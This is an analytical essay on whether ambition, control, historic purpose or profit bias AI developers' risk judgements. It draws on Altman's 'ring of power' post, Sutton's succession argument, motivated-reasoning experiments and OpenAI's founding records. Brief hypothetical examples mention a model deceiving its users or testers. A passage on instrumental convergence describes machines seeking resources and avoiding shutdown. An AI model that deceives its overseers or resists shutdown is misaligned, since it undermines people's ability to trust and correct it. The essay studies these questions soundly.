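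Under the priority rule, the first scientist to make a discovery gets the credit, however close the others were, which looks unfair. Michael Strevens's *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) argues that the rule allocates effort in the way that most benefits society. Society gains little from a second discovery of the same thing, so there is little reason to reward it.

If Kitcher and Strevens are right, it's a mistake to judge a field by its members' motives. A defender of the AI companies could add that founders who each want to be first will try methods that a single cautious institute would not.

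However, in the example a wrong method wastes only the time of the people who try it. Suppose that working on B carries a 2% chance of an accident that does 1,000 units of harm to outsiders, and that a solution is worth 10 units to the public. The three researchers on B raise the chance of a solution by 30 percentage points, which is worth 3 units, while the expected harm from an accident is 20. The public would want nobody to work on B. But the researchers' own chances of a prize haven't changed, and other people would suffer the accident, so three of them still choose it. Competition spreads the researchers across methods as before, but now this harms the public. Other researchers may even have neglected B because it was dangerous, in which case the prize draws people to it for a bad reason.

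The timing of rewards causes a similar problem. A team that wins by a week takes all the credit, while the public gets the discovery only a week sooner. In most of science, this mismatch produces hurried papers that other people can correct. If the hurry means skipping a safety test, the correction may come after the harm. (When several developers hurry at once, each also changes what the others think they can afford.)

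A research community can change what it rewards. It could refuse credit to people who put others at risk, and honour those who find flaws. Merton's account supports this, since he traces the desire for priority to the institution of science rather than to human nature. But in AI, scientific peers provide only part of the reward. Much of the rest comes from customers and investors, who don't bear most of the harm from an accident either.

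### Altman and the ring of power

The best-known discussion by an AI developer of the wish for control is a blog post that Sam Altman published on the afternoon of 10 April 2026. Early that day, someone had thrown a Molotov cocktail at his home, but nobody was hurt. The post was partly about the attack and partly about his decade at OpenAI, and in it he tried to explain why there had been so much "Shakespearean drama" among AI companies.

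Altman's explanation was that once people see AGI they can't unsee it. PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* reports that he thought this had a "ring of power" dynamic that "makes people do crazy things". The phrase alludes to *The Lord of the Rings*, in which a magic ring offers its bearer dominion over others and corrupts most of those who touch it. Altman added that the ring was "the totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'", not AGI itself.

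On Altman's account, the corruption comes from an idea about who should control the machine. That idea can influence people years before anyone has built an AGI, and it can influence even those who dislike power if they reason that somebody worse will otherwise gain control first. Tolkien's wizard Gandalf refuses the ring because he fears that his wish to do good with it would corrupt him.

A builder who reasons this way has to believe that someone will end up with decisive control, that the likely alternatives would misuse it, and that she would not. A wish for control can inflate her confidence in all three beliefs. Unlike a wish for status, it need not make her underestimate the machine's danger. The more dangerous she thinks the machine is, the more important it seems to have the right person in charge, so she could sincerely warn about the danger and build faster because of it.

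Her fear of the alternatives may also be reasonable. Dean Ball, in *These Parchment Barriers*, wrote that his new team at OpenAI regards concentrated power as the most serious long-run risk from AI. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who could refuse to cooperate. If machines can fight and administer, and data centres can produce the revenue, a state may no longer need most people's consent. Anyone persuaded by this argument has a good reason to care who controls the machines, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it led a builder to want control or she finds the argument appealing because she already wanted it.

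Altman's remedy was to share the technology widely and "for no one to have the ring". According to The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*, he proposed doing this by empowering individuals and making sure that the democratic system stays in control. He wanted OpenAI to have a voice "but not to have all the power".

A subscriber who can use a powerful model does not decide how the company trains it, what it will refuse to do or when to release its successor. Broad access spreads the benefits of the machine without necessarily spreading control over it. Democratic control would do more to share that power, provided that public officials could overrule the company. In November 2026 OpenAI added that commercial competition also helps prevent concentrated power, which may be true, but the argument gives every competitor a reason to keep building.

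Sharing technology can also give a company an advantage over its rivals. In October 2022, Altman emailed OpenAI's board to propose releasing a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and doing so before a competitor did. He thought this "helps discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and would make it harder for new efforts to raise money. The email came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and the programmer Simon Willison quoted it on his blog. A developer's willingness to give technology away is therefore poor evidence that it doesn't want control, though companies discuss competitors all the time and one email doesn't show that Altman was insincere four years later.

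### What critics and Altman make of his motives

Critics compared the post with OpenAI's conduct. Platformer's columnist, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, agreed with much of what Altman wrote about democracy, but pointed out that OpenAI had lobbied against a California safety bill and to weaken the European Union's AI Act. It had also backed an Illinois bill that would shield it from some liability for serious harm caused by its models. He conceded that lobbying is, to some extent, part of the democratic process, but objected that the company was helping to write rules that limit its own accountability. PC Gamer asked why an unelected executive should be a stakeholder at all if the aim is to democratise the technology.

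The ring had come up a year earlier, in an interview at the TED conference. Chris Anderson, who runs TED, showed Altman a picture of it and raised Elon Musk's claim that the ring had corrupted Altman. Altman asked for examples, and said that he had always cared about not destroying the world and still did. Anderson noted that the accusation could apply to Musk as well. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supplied eight examples in *OpenAI 13 Altman at TED and OpenAI cutting corners on safety*. He wrote that Altman had gone from supporting regulation to opposing it, and that Altman had said the board should be able to fire him but fought back when it did. Altman has said that he changed his mind about regulation.

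Altman also told Anderson that he was not the same person as before, that change happens gradually, and that he didn't feel any different. This doesn't show whether power has corrupted him, because someone slowly corrupted by power might say the same thing as anyone else who had grown ten years older.

Altman gives a more flattering account of his reasons for founding OpenAI. The interviewer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* told Altman that, looking back, he saw "an incredibly ambitious young man" putting himself in position to build a transformative technology, and asked for the personal reason. Altman began with a belief about AGI that he said he had held since before the company existed. He has also written that he gets to do the work he dreamed of as a little kid. In the April post he said he was proud of having resisted Musk's attempt to gain sole control of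 OpenAI, a reference to negotiations in 2017. He was less proud of his aversion to conflict. Infobae's *Sam Altman, creador de ChatGPT, afirma que “el temor y la ansiedad* (2026) reports him as saying that it had caused great pain to him and to the company.

Someone could refuse Musk control because they wanted it themselves or because they wanted nobody to have it. Altman's consistency is slightly better evidence in his favour. He wrote in June 2025 that superintelligence should not be too concentrated in any person, company or country, and he returned to the question of who will hold power in *Our principles* (2026). That August he warned a podcaster about control by a handful of companies or people, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). The Common Reader's *The St. Louisan Who Could Rule the World* reports that he remarked in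 2016 that if he weren't involved, he would ask why these people got to decide what happened to him. He evidently understood the outsider's complaint from early on. A case in which he or his company gave up a decision they could have kept would be stronger evidence.

### Making history, and making successors

The wish for a place in history appears in how builders describe the scale of their work. Altman wrote in 2025 that the AI industry was "building a brain for the world", and that a plan for a factory producing a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week would be the "coolest and most important infrastructure project ever". He may be right, but a person who wants a place in history has a motive to believe that a turning point is happening now and depends on her project. That belief makes ordinary harms look small by comparison. It also makes delay look harmful, because each year of waiting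 is a year without the benefits she expects.

For some people the purpose goes beyond human history. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), argued in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* that people should prepare for machines to succeed humanity and should not fear it. He gave the argument in four steps in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel:

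1. No authority speaks for humanity as a whole or can set a single policy for it.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings tend to gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession by AI or AI-enhanced people is inevitable. He thinks how we feel about it is partly up to us. We can see the machines as our offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified.

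Musk has testified that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, held a view of this kind and called him a "speciesist" for favouring humans over machines. Musk was suing OpenAI when he testified, runs a competing AI company, and has used his quarrel with Page to explain why he helped to found OpenAI. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark described hearing the two men argue and reported the same word, though Musk had by then given millions of dollars to Tegmark's institute. Page is not publicly known to have given his own version.

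"Speciesism" comes from the debate about animals, where it means a prejudice in favour of one's own species, by analogy with racism. Whether the accusation is fair depends partly on what the machines would be like. If they had no experiences, replacing us with them might leave nobody to enjoy the future, however clever they were. If they had rich and happy lives, it would be harder to explain why only human lives should count. Even then, people alive today could object that they hadn't agreed to be replaced. Someone who thinks a machine's life is worth as much as a person's doesn't have to accept replacing people who want to go on living.

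None of this has to involve bias. Two directors might both believe that a launch carries a 2% chance of machines permanently taking humanity's place. If one counts that outcome as a loss of 1,000 units, while the other thinks the machines would be worthy heirs and counts it as no loss, they will reach opposite decisions. No safety test could resolve their disagreement, because they already agree about the facts. Calling the second director biased assumes that the first one's values are right, and people who defend humanity are hardly neutral either, since they have a stake in the outcome.

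The second director's motive could still be corrupting if she worked for a company that had promised to keep people in control. She would have a duty to keep that promise, and she would break it by launching because she secretly didn't mind people losing control. Sutton differs from her because he argues for his view in public, where anyone can answer him. Altman has taken the opposite side from Sutton, writing in September 2026 that OpenAI is "unapologetically on Team Humanity", as The Western Journal's *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way* reports.

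Values can also bias beliefs about facts. Someone who would welcome succession by machines has a motive to believe that it is inevitable, because then nobody is to blame for it, and a motive to expect the machines to be kind. Evidence can count for or against both predictions. For example, Sutton's conclusion would be much weaker if governments agreed on limits to superintelligence and could enforce them.

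### Ambition or money

Geoffrey Hinton offered a less dramatic explanation in March 2026, saying that the owners of AI companies care more about short-term profit than about the endgame, and that researchers tend to concentrate on the problem in front of them. Jacobin's *The Hollow Crown of ChatGPT’s Head Honcho* (2026) goes further and argues that Altman's rise or fall hardly matters, because the industry will demand scale and speed whoever is in charge. If that is right, critics who study the characters of a few founders are missing the main cause of the industry's behaviour.

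| Motive | Judgement it is most likely to bend | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Whether the system is ready, and how good rivals' work is | Launch sooner; underrate rivals |
| Control | Who can be trusted with the machine | Overrate oneself; resist outside limits |
| Historic or cosmic purpose | How much present harm and delay matter | Accept more harm; treat waiting as very costly |
| Money | Whether the product will sell, and what rules will cost | Launch sooner; oppose costly rules |

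Unlike the other motives, money can be divided. Investors could, in principle, compensate a company for waiting a year, or two companies could split a market. But nobody can split being first, and a person who wants sole control loses it as soon as she shares it. A successionist may not care about any payment. The desire for profit can also encourage caution, which ambition often doesn't, because lawsuits and frightened customers cost money.

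Most of what developers do fits several of these explanations. A company that launches early and lobbies against regulation could be after profit, glory or control. The 2022 email fits profit and control about equally well, since keeping new rivals from raising money serves both. To separate the motives, we need cases where they would lead to different choices. Founders sometimes have to choose between more money and more votes, and their choice is better evidence of their motives than anything they say about it. The 2017 negotiations at OpenAI were partly about such a choice. A status-seeker might rush an announcement to beat a rival's even when waiting would lose no sales. A wish to make history would show if developers kept pursuing superintelligence after learning that modest, specialised AI could cure the same diseases and earn the same profits.

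A developer's motive for keeping a powerful model in-house is harder to identify. Doing so gives up revenue, which counts against profit as the motive, but a developer might do it to stay ahead or because the model isn't safe. Internal documents from the time would help distinguish these motives, especially if their writers didn't expect outsiders to read them.

A change of leader would test Jacobin's view. If a new chief executive with a different temperament made the same decisions under the same investors, the pressure probably came from the industry. If the decisions changed, the old leader's motives probably mattered. But boards and investors tend to choose successors who share their aims, which weakens the test.

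The same weakness suggests that ambition and profit may not be rival explanations. Hinton was describing owners and researchers, who can work at the same company for different reasons. Investors also decide which founders get billions of dollars. A founder who believes he is making history will take risks that someone looking for a good income would refuse. If those risks offer the largest returns, investors looking only for profit will keep putting ambitious people in charge.

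## How wanting a result bends the reading of evidence

The charge against people who build AI assumes that a strong wish can distort the judgement of people who are trying to be fair. Some psychologists argued in the 1970s that every experiment said to demonstrate this had another explanation, though critics often treat it as common knowledge. Researchers have since run better experiments, in which they randomly assigned people to a side, paid them to be accurate anyway, and measured how far the two sides' estimates differed. Almost all of this work studies lawyers, auditors, therapists and students, so applying it to people who build AI requires a further inference.

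### How a wish becomes a belief

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) proposed a mechanism that psychologists still use. She distinguished wanting an accurate answer, whatever it turns out to be, from wanting a particular answer. People often want both. In Kunda's view, people who want a particular answer still try to be rational. They accept it only if they can build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, but their wish affects how they build that case.

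Suppose an AI researcher hopes that a new model is safe, but a test suggests that it deceives its users. She worries that the result may be true, so she looks for flaws in the test. Kunda gives the example of someone thinking that if a study's method were poor, "I wouldn't have to believe it". The researcher probably would not have looked for flaws if the model had passed.

Wanting a result affects what a researcher finds when she searches her memory for evidence. Kunda and two colleagues led some people to think that introversion was desirable and others to think that extraversion was, then asked them to recall their own past behaviour. Those led to value introversion recalled more introverted memories and were more likely to recall one first. Likewise, the researcher may remember three tests that turned out to have bugs and forget the ten that didn't.

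She also holds the test to a stricter standard than she would if the news were good. In another experiment, people read a detailed account of a study on caffeine and a serious disease. In half the versions caffeine made the disease worse, and in the other half it held the disease back. Readers whose habits made the result unwelcome listed fewer strengths in the study and rated its methods less sound.

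Finally, she has to decide when she has looked hard enough. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski called this point "freezing" and argued that a wish can determine when people reach it. Kunda agreed, but thought that wishes also change which beliefs and rules people consult before they reach it.

A researcher who stops testing as soon as she gets good news can seriously underestimate a risk, even if every test is genuine and she has a sensible reason for each repeat. Suppose a test flags a dangerous model 80% of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 20% of the time, and she initially thinks there is a 10% chance that her model is dangerous. If she runs the test once and the model passes, that chance falls to 2.7%. Now suppose she accepts any pass at once but repeats the test after a failure, up to two more times, in case something went wrong. If the repeats are independent, a dangerous model will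 pass 49% of the time instead of 20%. Of all the models that pass this way, 5.2% are dangerous, and of those that failed twice before passing, 31% are. If she reports a 2.7% risk for every pass, she understates the average risk by about half.

Someone who has gone through these steps has reasons for her conclusion. She doesn't realise that if she had wanted a different result, she would have recalled different memories and applied different rules, and might even have justified the opposite view. Kunda, borrowing a phrase from two other psychologists, calls this an "illusion of objectivity". It explains how the director could sincerely misread a 2% risk as 0.8%, since nothing she did would have felt like cheating.

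Trying harder to be accurate helps only sometimes. People make fewer of several common errors if they learn, before seeing the evidence, that they will have to justify their views to others. But Kunda suspected that when people want the truth and also want a particular answer, extra effort could make the bias worse by giving them more material to support that answer. Nobody had properly tested this when she wrote.

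Intelligence can also help people reach the conclusion they want. In a well-known puzzle, a witness says that the car in a hit-and-run accident was a green cab. People asked how likely this is usually ignore how few of the city's cabs are green, but those asked to answer as the green cab company's lawyer took it into account. They already knew the right statistical principle and used it when it helped their side, though Kunda notes that they may simply have thought harder. Someone with more training has more such principles to choose from. The legal scholar Dan Kahan wrote in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that goals can steer slow, systematic analysis as well as gut reactions, and that researchers have found this in expert scientists too. He added that people may notice it only in those who disagree with them.

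Kunda also thought that evidence limits what people can believe. Extraverts who had learned to value introversion rated themselves as less extraverted than before, but still as extraverts. The people who read about caffeine could tell the strong parts of an unwelcome study from the weak ones. If she is right, builders could not convince themselves that a danger didn't exist after clear and repeated evidence of it. They would have much more freedom to believe the forecast they prefer about a machine that nobody has built.

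### The motorcyclist and the driver

The best-known test of how a stake in the outcome affects honest estimates is a mock-lawsuit experiment that Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer published in 1995. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the design. A motorcyclist is suing a driver for $100,000 over an accident. Two people read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, guess how much the judge awarded, and then have half an hour to agree on a settlement. Each gets a dollar if their guess is within $5,000 of the actual award. Both pay legal fees for delay, and if they fail to agree, the judge's award of $30,560 applies.

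The only difference between the groups was when people learned which side they were on. Some pairs learned before reading the testimony, and others learned after reading it and making their guesses, just before bargaining. When people knew their sides first, motorcyclists guessed about $18,600 more than drivers on average, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned afterwards, the gap was about $6,900, and 6% failed to settle. That smaller gap must have been chance, because nobody knew their side when they guessed.

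A bias that depends on the order of events fits Kunda's account, because a wish can influence how someone reads evidence only if they have the wish while reading. Such a bias also suggests that a developer's staff should write down what would count as a dangerous result before they have a model to defend.

*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Settlements again became rarer when people knew their sides first, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis favoured there being no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still counted the replication as a success. The direction of the original result is therefore more trustworthy than its size. They also found that people who knew their sides gave more weight to the arguments that favoured them, and that this accounted for the whole effect on settlement.

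A larger study strengthens the evidence for the effect on forecasts. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, analysed a classroom exercise in which 391 law students acted out a Supreme Court argument about insider trading. The students were randomly assigned to argue for the government, argue for the defendant or play a judge. Afterwards, over 50% of the government's advocates predicted that the government would win, compared with fewer than 20% of the defendant's. In most of the classes, the students had known their sides for 40 minutes or less. Reminding some of them that they were now answering as neutral observers made no detectable difference.

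The bias in Spamann's study shows in the gap between the two groups, because their average predictions can't both be right. No single prediction could be proved biased, since nobody knew the right answer. Similarly, a gap between insiders' and outsiders' forecasts about superintelligence could show that something has distorted somebody's judgement, without showing whose.

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports another experiment with the motorcycle case, which tested a way to remove the bias. The researchers asked half of 98 business students to list the weaknesses in their own case before they bargained. Among pairs who did this, 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of the rest, and the gap between the two sides' forecasts was about $4,700, compared with $21,800. Two of the three researchers had earlier found that just telling people about the bias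 had no effect. People who heard about it expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

These participants were students, and professionals with more experience might do better. But Landeo (2014) concludes in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions* that the bias generally persists despite experience and attempts to remove it. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) also report signs of the bias in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*. Autor points out that this study was not an experiment and that negotiators may exaggerate for tactical reasons.

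The bias also varies from person to person. Stark and Milyavsky tested 468 students from twelve American law schools and found that it was stronger in those with a greater need for clear answers. Such people may find it especially hard to leave open whether an AI model is safe.

### Paid to be accurate

If people with a stake only exaggerate in public, they should give an honest figure when the answer is private and accuracy pays. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested this with 112 people in groups of four. Two played the buyer and seller of a fictitious company, and each had an agent to advise them. The agents first gave public advice, then privately wrote down what they really thought the company was worth. They earned an extra $3 if their private estimate was within $3 million of a valuation by eight professors of accounting and finance.

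The professors estimated $14 million. Sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents $9.8 million, though both groups had read the same documents and now had a reason to set their roles aside. Most of the agents probably believed their own estimates. They knew their roles had influenced them but greatly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought their estimates were about $130,000 too low, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

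Some agents received a flat fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped that the client would reward them with further business. These differences had no clear effect on the private valuations. In a further experiment, every agent received the same flat fee, and the sellers' agents still gave higher valuations than the buyers' agents, $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Chatting with clients beforehand, rather than never meeting them, made no clear difference. Of these agents, 57% bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors' valuation, but only 25% were that close.

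Being on a side seems to have been enough to bias judgement. This matters for AI researchers because they can give up their shares in a company more easily than they can stop belonging to it. Money may still matter, though. The payments were only a few dollars, and with about nine agents for each combination of role and pay, the experimenters could easily have missed a moderate effect. In a field experiment in India, auditors reported pollution more truthfully after reforms that changed, among other things, who chose and paid them.

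Moore and colleagues also tested 139 professional auditors on five accounting problems to which the rules gave no clear answer. Those who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The gap is modest, and although the auditors' own opinions of the correct accounting leaned the same way, that difference could have been due to chance. But the auditors had good reason to be careful, because they had recently left Arthur Andersen, which had closed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and they had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias".

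In real firms such pressures last for years. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often don't know how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. An auditor who would refuse a bribe can still come to see each doubtful entry the way her client does.

### Researchers and their favourite therapies

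The closest evidence on how people judge an idea they have spent a career on, rather than a made-up dispute they have argued for an hour, comes from psychotherapy. There, the people who invented a treatment, or trained in it, often run the trials that compare it with others. Psychologists call their attachment to the treatment "researcher allegiance". It resembles an AI researcher's wish to see her own approach succeed, although therapists can also earn money from books and training courses.

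Thomas Munder and colleagues (2013) combined the results of 30 meta-analyses, each of which had pooled many studies. They found a correlation of 0.26 between researchers' allegiance to a treatment and its outcome, meaning that treatments tended to do better in trials run by researchers who favoured them. Psychologists usually call a correlation of this size moderate, and it corresponds to about 7% of the variation in results.

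The correlation doesn't show that allegiance caused the better results, since researchers may favour a treatment because it works. Munder and other colleagues had tested that explanation in 2012 by comparing treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder that other evidence suggested were about equally good. If that were the whole explanation, allegiance should not have predicted the results of these comparisons, but it explained 12% of their variation. However, Munder's group judged each researcher's allegiance from the published trial report, which researchers usually write after they know the results. Researchers may also be more skilful at delivering a therapy they believe in. A trial would then measure a real difference, but not one that other clinics could expect.

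Munder and colleagues also found a larger correlation in the meta-analyses whose authors believed in allegiance bias, which suggests that people who study bias can also favour their own theories.

In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, Andreas Lundh and colleagues examined 75 papers on commercial sponsorship of research. Studies of drugs and medical devices were 27% more likely to report favourable results when the manufacturer had sponsored them, and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. These figures are ratios, while Munder's is a correlation, so we can't use them to determine whether money or attachment distorts research more.

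The usual checks on a trial's quality, such as whether the investigators hid which patients got which treatment, did not explain the sponsorship difference. A sponsor can measure everything correctly and still get a favorable result by choosing a weak comparison treatment or a convenient measure of success. A researcher can make the same choices out of attachment to a therapy. AI developers make comparable choices when they decide which dangers to test for and what counts as passing.

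### Starting from different beliefs

Two people can also read the same evidence differently because they began with different beliefs. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand raised this objection in 2020 to studies of political bias. In a typical study, supporters of two parties read the same report, and each group finds it more convincing when it suits their politics. But the groups usually disagreed about the facts beforehand, and it is sensible to be more suspicious of a report that contradicts what you have good reason to believe. If your bathroom scales showed that you had gained 20 kilograms overnight, you would suspect that they were faulty.

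Suppose two researchers learn that a model has deceived its testers, and both think such deception is twice as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. One had put the chance of danger at 1% and should now say 2%. The other had put it at 30% and should now say 46%. They have given the evidence the same weight, but the gap between them has grown from 29 percentage points to 44. An onlooker could easily mistake the first researcher's calm for self-deception.

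The objection is especially strong for AI, because people choose where to work. A researcher who thinks superintelligence will be safe is more likely to take a job building it. Developers' staff could therefore be more optimistic than their critics even if salary and ambition changed no one's mind. But the researcher may have formed her view as a student who already longed to work on the problem, so her desire could have influenced her beliefs before she took the job.

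In 1990, Kunda accepted that a similar objection applied to many of the studies she reviewed. She had tried to address it in her own work by asking men and women to read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, although they presumably had the same general beliefs about caffeine. The difference among women appeared only when the article described the danger as serious.

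Random assignment gives a better answer, because the two sides in the motorcycle case had no reason to start with different beliefs about it. In a study by Klein and Kunda, people learned that a man would be either their partner or their opponent in a later game, then watched him get a perfect score in a history quiz. Future opponents rated him as less able than future partners did, and thought that luck played a larger part in the game and that the average student was better at it. All of them still rated him above average.

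Spamann questions whether such biases come from wishes at all. They can persist after people have given up their roles and have nothing left to gain, perhaps because those people have built a coherent story around their side and can't see past it. He points out that a lawyer's forecast will be wrong whatever the cause. But the cause matters in the charge against the builders, which blames their desire for the machine. If the bias comes from immersion in one side of an argument, an unambitious employee could be as biased as a visionary founder, and replacing the founder would not solve the problem. Psychologists have not settled such questions, and *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, a review by Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), discusses three that are still open.

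Experiments have established that giving people a side can bias their sincere judgements, and some, like the quiz study, suggest that wishes are a cause. None shows how large the effect would be in someone who has wanted to build a superintelligence for twenty years. Such a wish is much stronger than any an experimenter can produce in an afternoon, but a developer also has colleagues who argue back, and she will eventually find out whether some of her forecasts were wrong.

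### Bengio looks the other way

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks, has described something like this in himself. He had been a professor in Montreal for over three decades, and TIME wrote in 2023 that higher salaries in industry had never enticed him. His stake in AI was mostly curiosity, reputation and his sense of having done good.

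In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls reading a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book about losing control of superhuman machines. He understood the argument intellectually but kept feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophe. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was impressed. By the following summer he had cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

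Bengio thinks the change was hard because it threatened his view of himself. He writes that most people want to believe their work does good, and will either brush aside the thought that it might be terribly destructive or look for reassuring arguments. He told TIME it was challenging to realise that work he had thought would be great for humanity "may actually be catastrophic".

Bengio's story also fits a less psychological explanation. If he honestly believed that human-level AI was at least decades away, he had a fair reason to spend his time on other things. When a surprisingly capable system appeared, he changed his mind within months, as an open-minded person should. Looking for a new system's failures is also part of a scientist's job. Bengio mentions both the reasonable arguments he accepted at the time and the discomfort he was avoiding.

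Self-report can establish that someone felt a pull towards a comfortable belief, which outsiders could hardly learn otherwise, but it is much weaker evidence of how much the pull affected his beliefs. The agents who valued the fictitious company underestimated their own bias within an hour or so of forming it, and Bengio was looking back over several years, after he had come to think that his former view was wrong. People who have changed their minds may look for an explanation of their earlier error, and human weakness is an easy one to find. His account also provides no evidence about researchers who examined themselves as carefully and found no such pull.

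Bengio asks people with strong positions on both sides to examine the feelings behind their certainty, "including myself of course!", and objects both to confident predictions of doom and to dismissing the danger as science fiction. The request is fair, because people who warn about AI also have things to gain, such as attention and a sense of purpose. Meindertsma and Igor Ivanov, who both fear that AI could destroy humanity, suggest in a published conversation that sceptics could find plenty of delusions among people who share that fear. Ivanov, a psychotherapist who treats people working on AI safety and is a researcher himself, says he finds the work "a lot of fun", and he would lose it if the danger turned out to be small.

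### What surveys of AI researchers can't separate

Surveys could show whether many other researchers resemble Bengio. In a survey of 111 AI experts that Severin Field published in 2025, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that machines with very different goals would all have reason to seek resources and avoid being shut down. The least concerned experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas.

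Some of these experts may have avoided the arguments because they didn't want to be persuaded, as Bengio's account suggests. Others may never have come across them, or may have thought the risk too small to be worth reading about. Concern could also come before familiarity with the arguments, since people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because it measured what people knew and believed, but not what they wanted.

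Tappin's objection would apply to a comparison of risk estimates by employer. If staff at AI companies gave lower estimates than university researchers, the reason might be that optimists had taken the company jobs, and if they gave higher ones, it might be that they had seen more capable systems than outsiders had. No survey of AI researchers seems to have isolated the effect of motive.

Asking the same people for their estimates before, during and after their time at a developer would help, though people often leave because their opinions have changed. A developer could run a better test by copying the mock lawsuit and randomly assigning willing new staff either to the team preparing a model for launch or to the team looking for reasons to delay it. After three months, everyone would estimate the risk from the same test results. Both teams would have to see the same evidence during those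 months, so that a difference between their estimates could not come from what they had learned on the job.

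## The OpenAI record as a test case

Nobody can randomly assign people to want a superintelligence for ten years, so evidence about real builders has to come from what they wrote and did while they were making decisions. OpenAI has left the fullest record of this kind. Elon Musk helped to found it in 2015, left its board in 2018 and sued it in 2024. The trial, in the spring of 2026, made public emails, diary entries and what The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called sometimes embarrassing text messages. Outsiders know far less about what the founders of Anthropic or DeepMind wrote to one another, so using OpenAI as the test case does not imply that it is the worst developer.

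Musk's lawyers quoted selected passages that made OpenAI's leaders look greedy, and OpenAI published longer selections that made Musk look domineering. Musk owns a competitor, xAI, and OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, so what Musk and OpenAI's leaders wrote at the time is better evidence than what either side has said since.

To show that a motive corrupted someone's judgement in any of these episodes, we need to know what that person wanted, which judgement changed, and whether something more ordinary explains the change.

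### The founders' first worries

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email to Musk from Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and he thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for someone other than Google to do it first.

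That November he described his plan for a non-profit whose bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Musk preferred an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside it. In an email that OpenAI (2024) later published, he objected that paying staff a non-profit salary plus Y Combinator stock "muddies the alignment of incentives".

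Before they announced OpenAI, the founders had thought about the technology's dangers, the risk of one company controlling it, and how pay could conflict with the mission. But Altman's argument also made safety a reason to be first. Someone who wanted to protect humanity would have done the same thing in 2015 as someone who wanted to beat Google.

### The 2017 negotiations

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's researchers had concluded that progress depended mainly on computing power. Ilya Sutskever told Musk in July that OpenAI needed the best AI results each year and an "overwhelming hardware advantage". He thought it possible to build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware, which was still far more than OpenAI's donors were giving. Musk, Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, agreed to set up a for-profit company, then spent about six weeks negotiating who would own and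 run it.

Musk wanted between 50% and 60% of the shares, according to a text from Shivon Zilis, his go-between. In an email of 13 September he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He imagined a board that would grow to 12 or 16 people, on which he would have a quarter of the influence. OpenAI has since said that he demanded absolute control, which overstates what he wrote.

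But the details of his proposal partly support OpenAI's description. Musk, through his investment round, would appoint four directors, and the other three founders would hold three seats. New directors could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. Once Musk had filled his four seats, any two of his appointees could have blocked a new director, so his control would have faded only if they allowed it. Altman testified that Musk refused to sign a contract promising to give up control later, and that when the others asked what would happen if he died, he said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children". Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports this testimony, which Altman gave as a defendant in Musk's lawsuit.

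Musk had ordinary reasons for these demands. Investors who provide most of the funding often ask for majority control, and Musk was OpenAI's biggest backer, eventually giving about $38 million. He thought his share should reflect that. By OpenAI's account, he also said that not having control had hurt him before.

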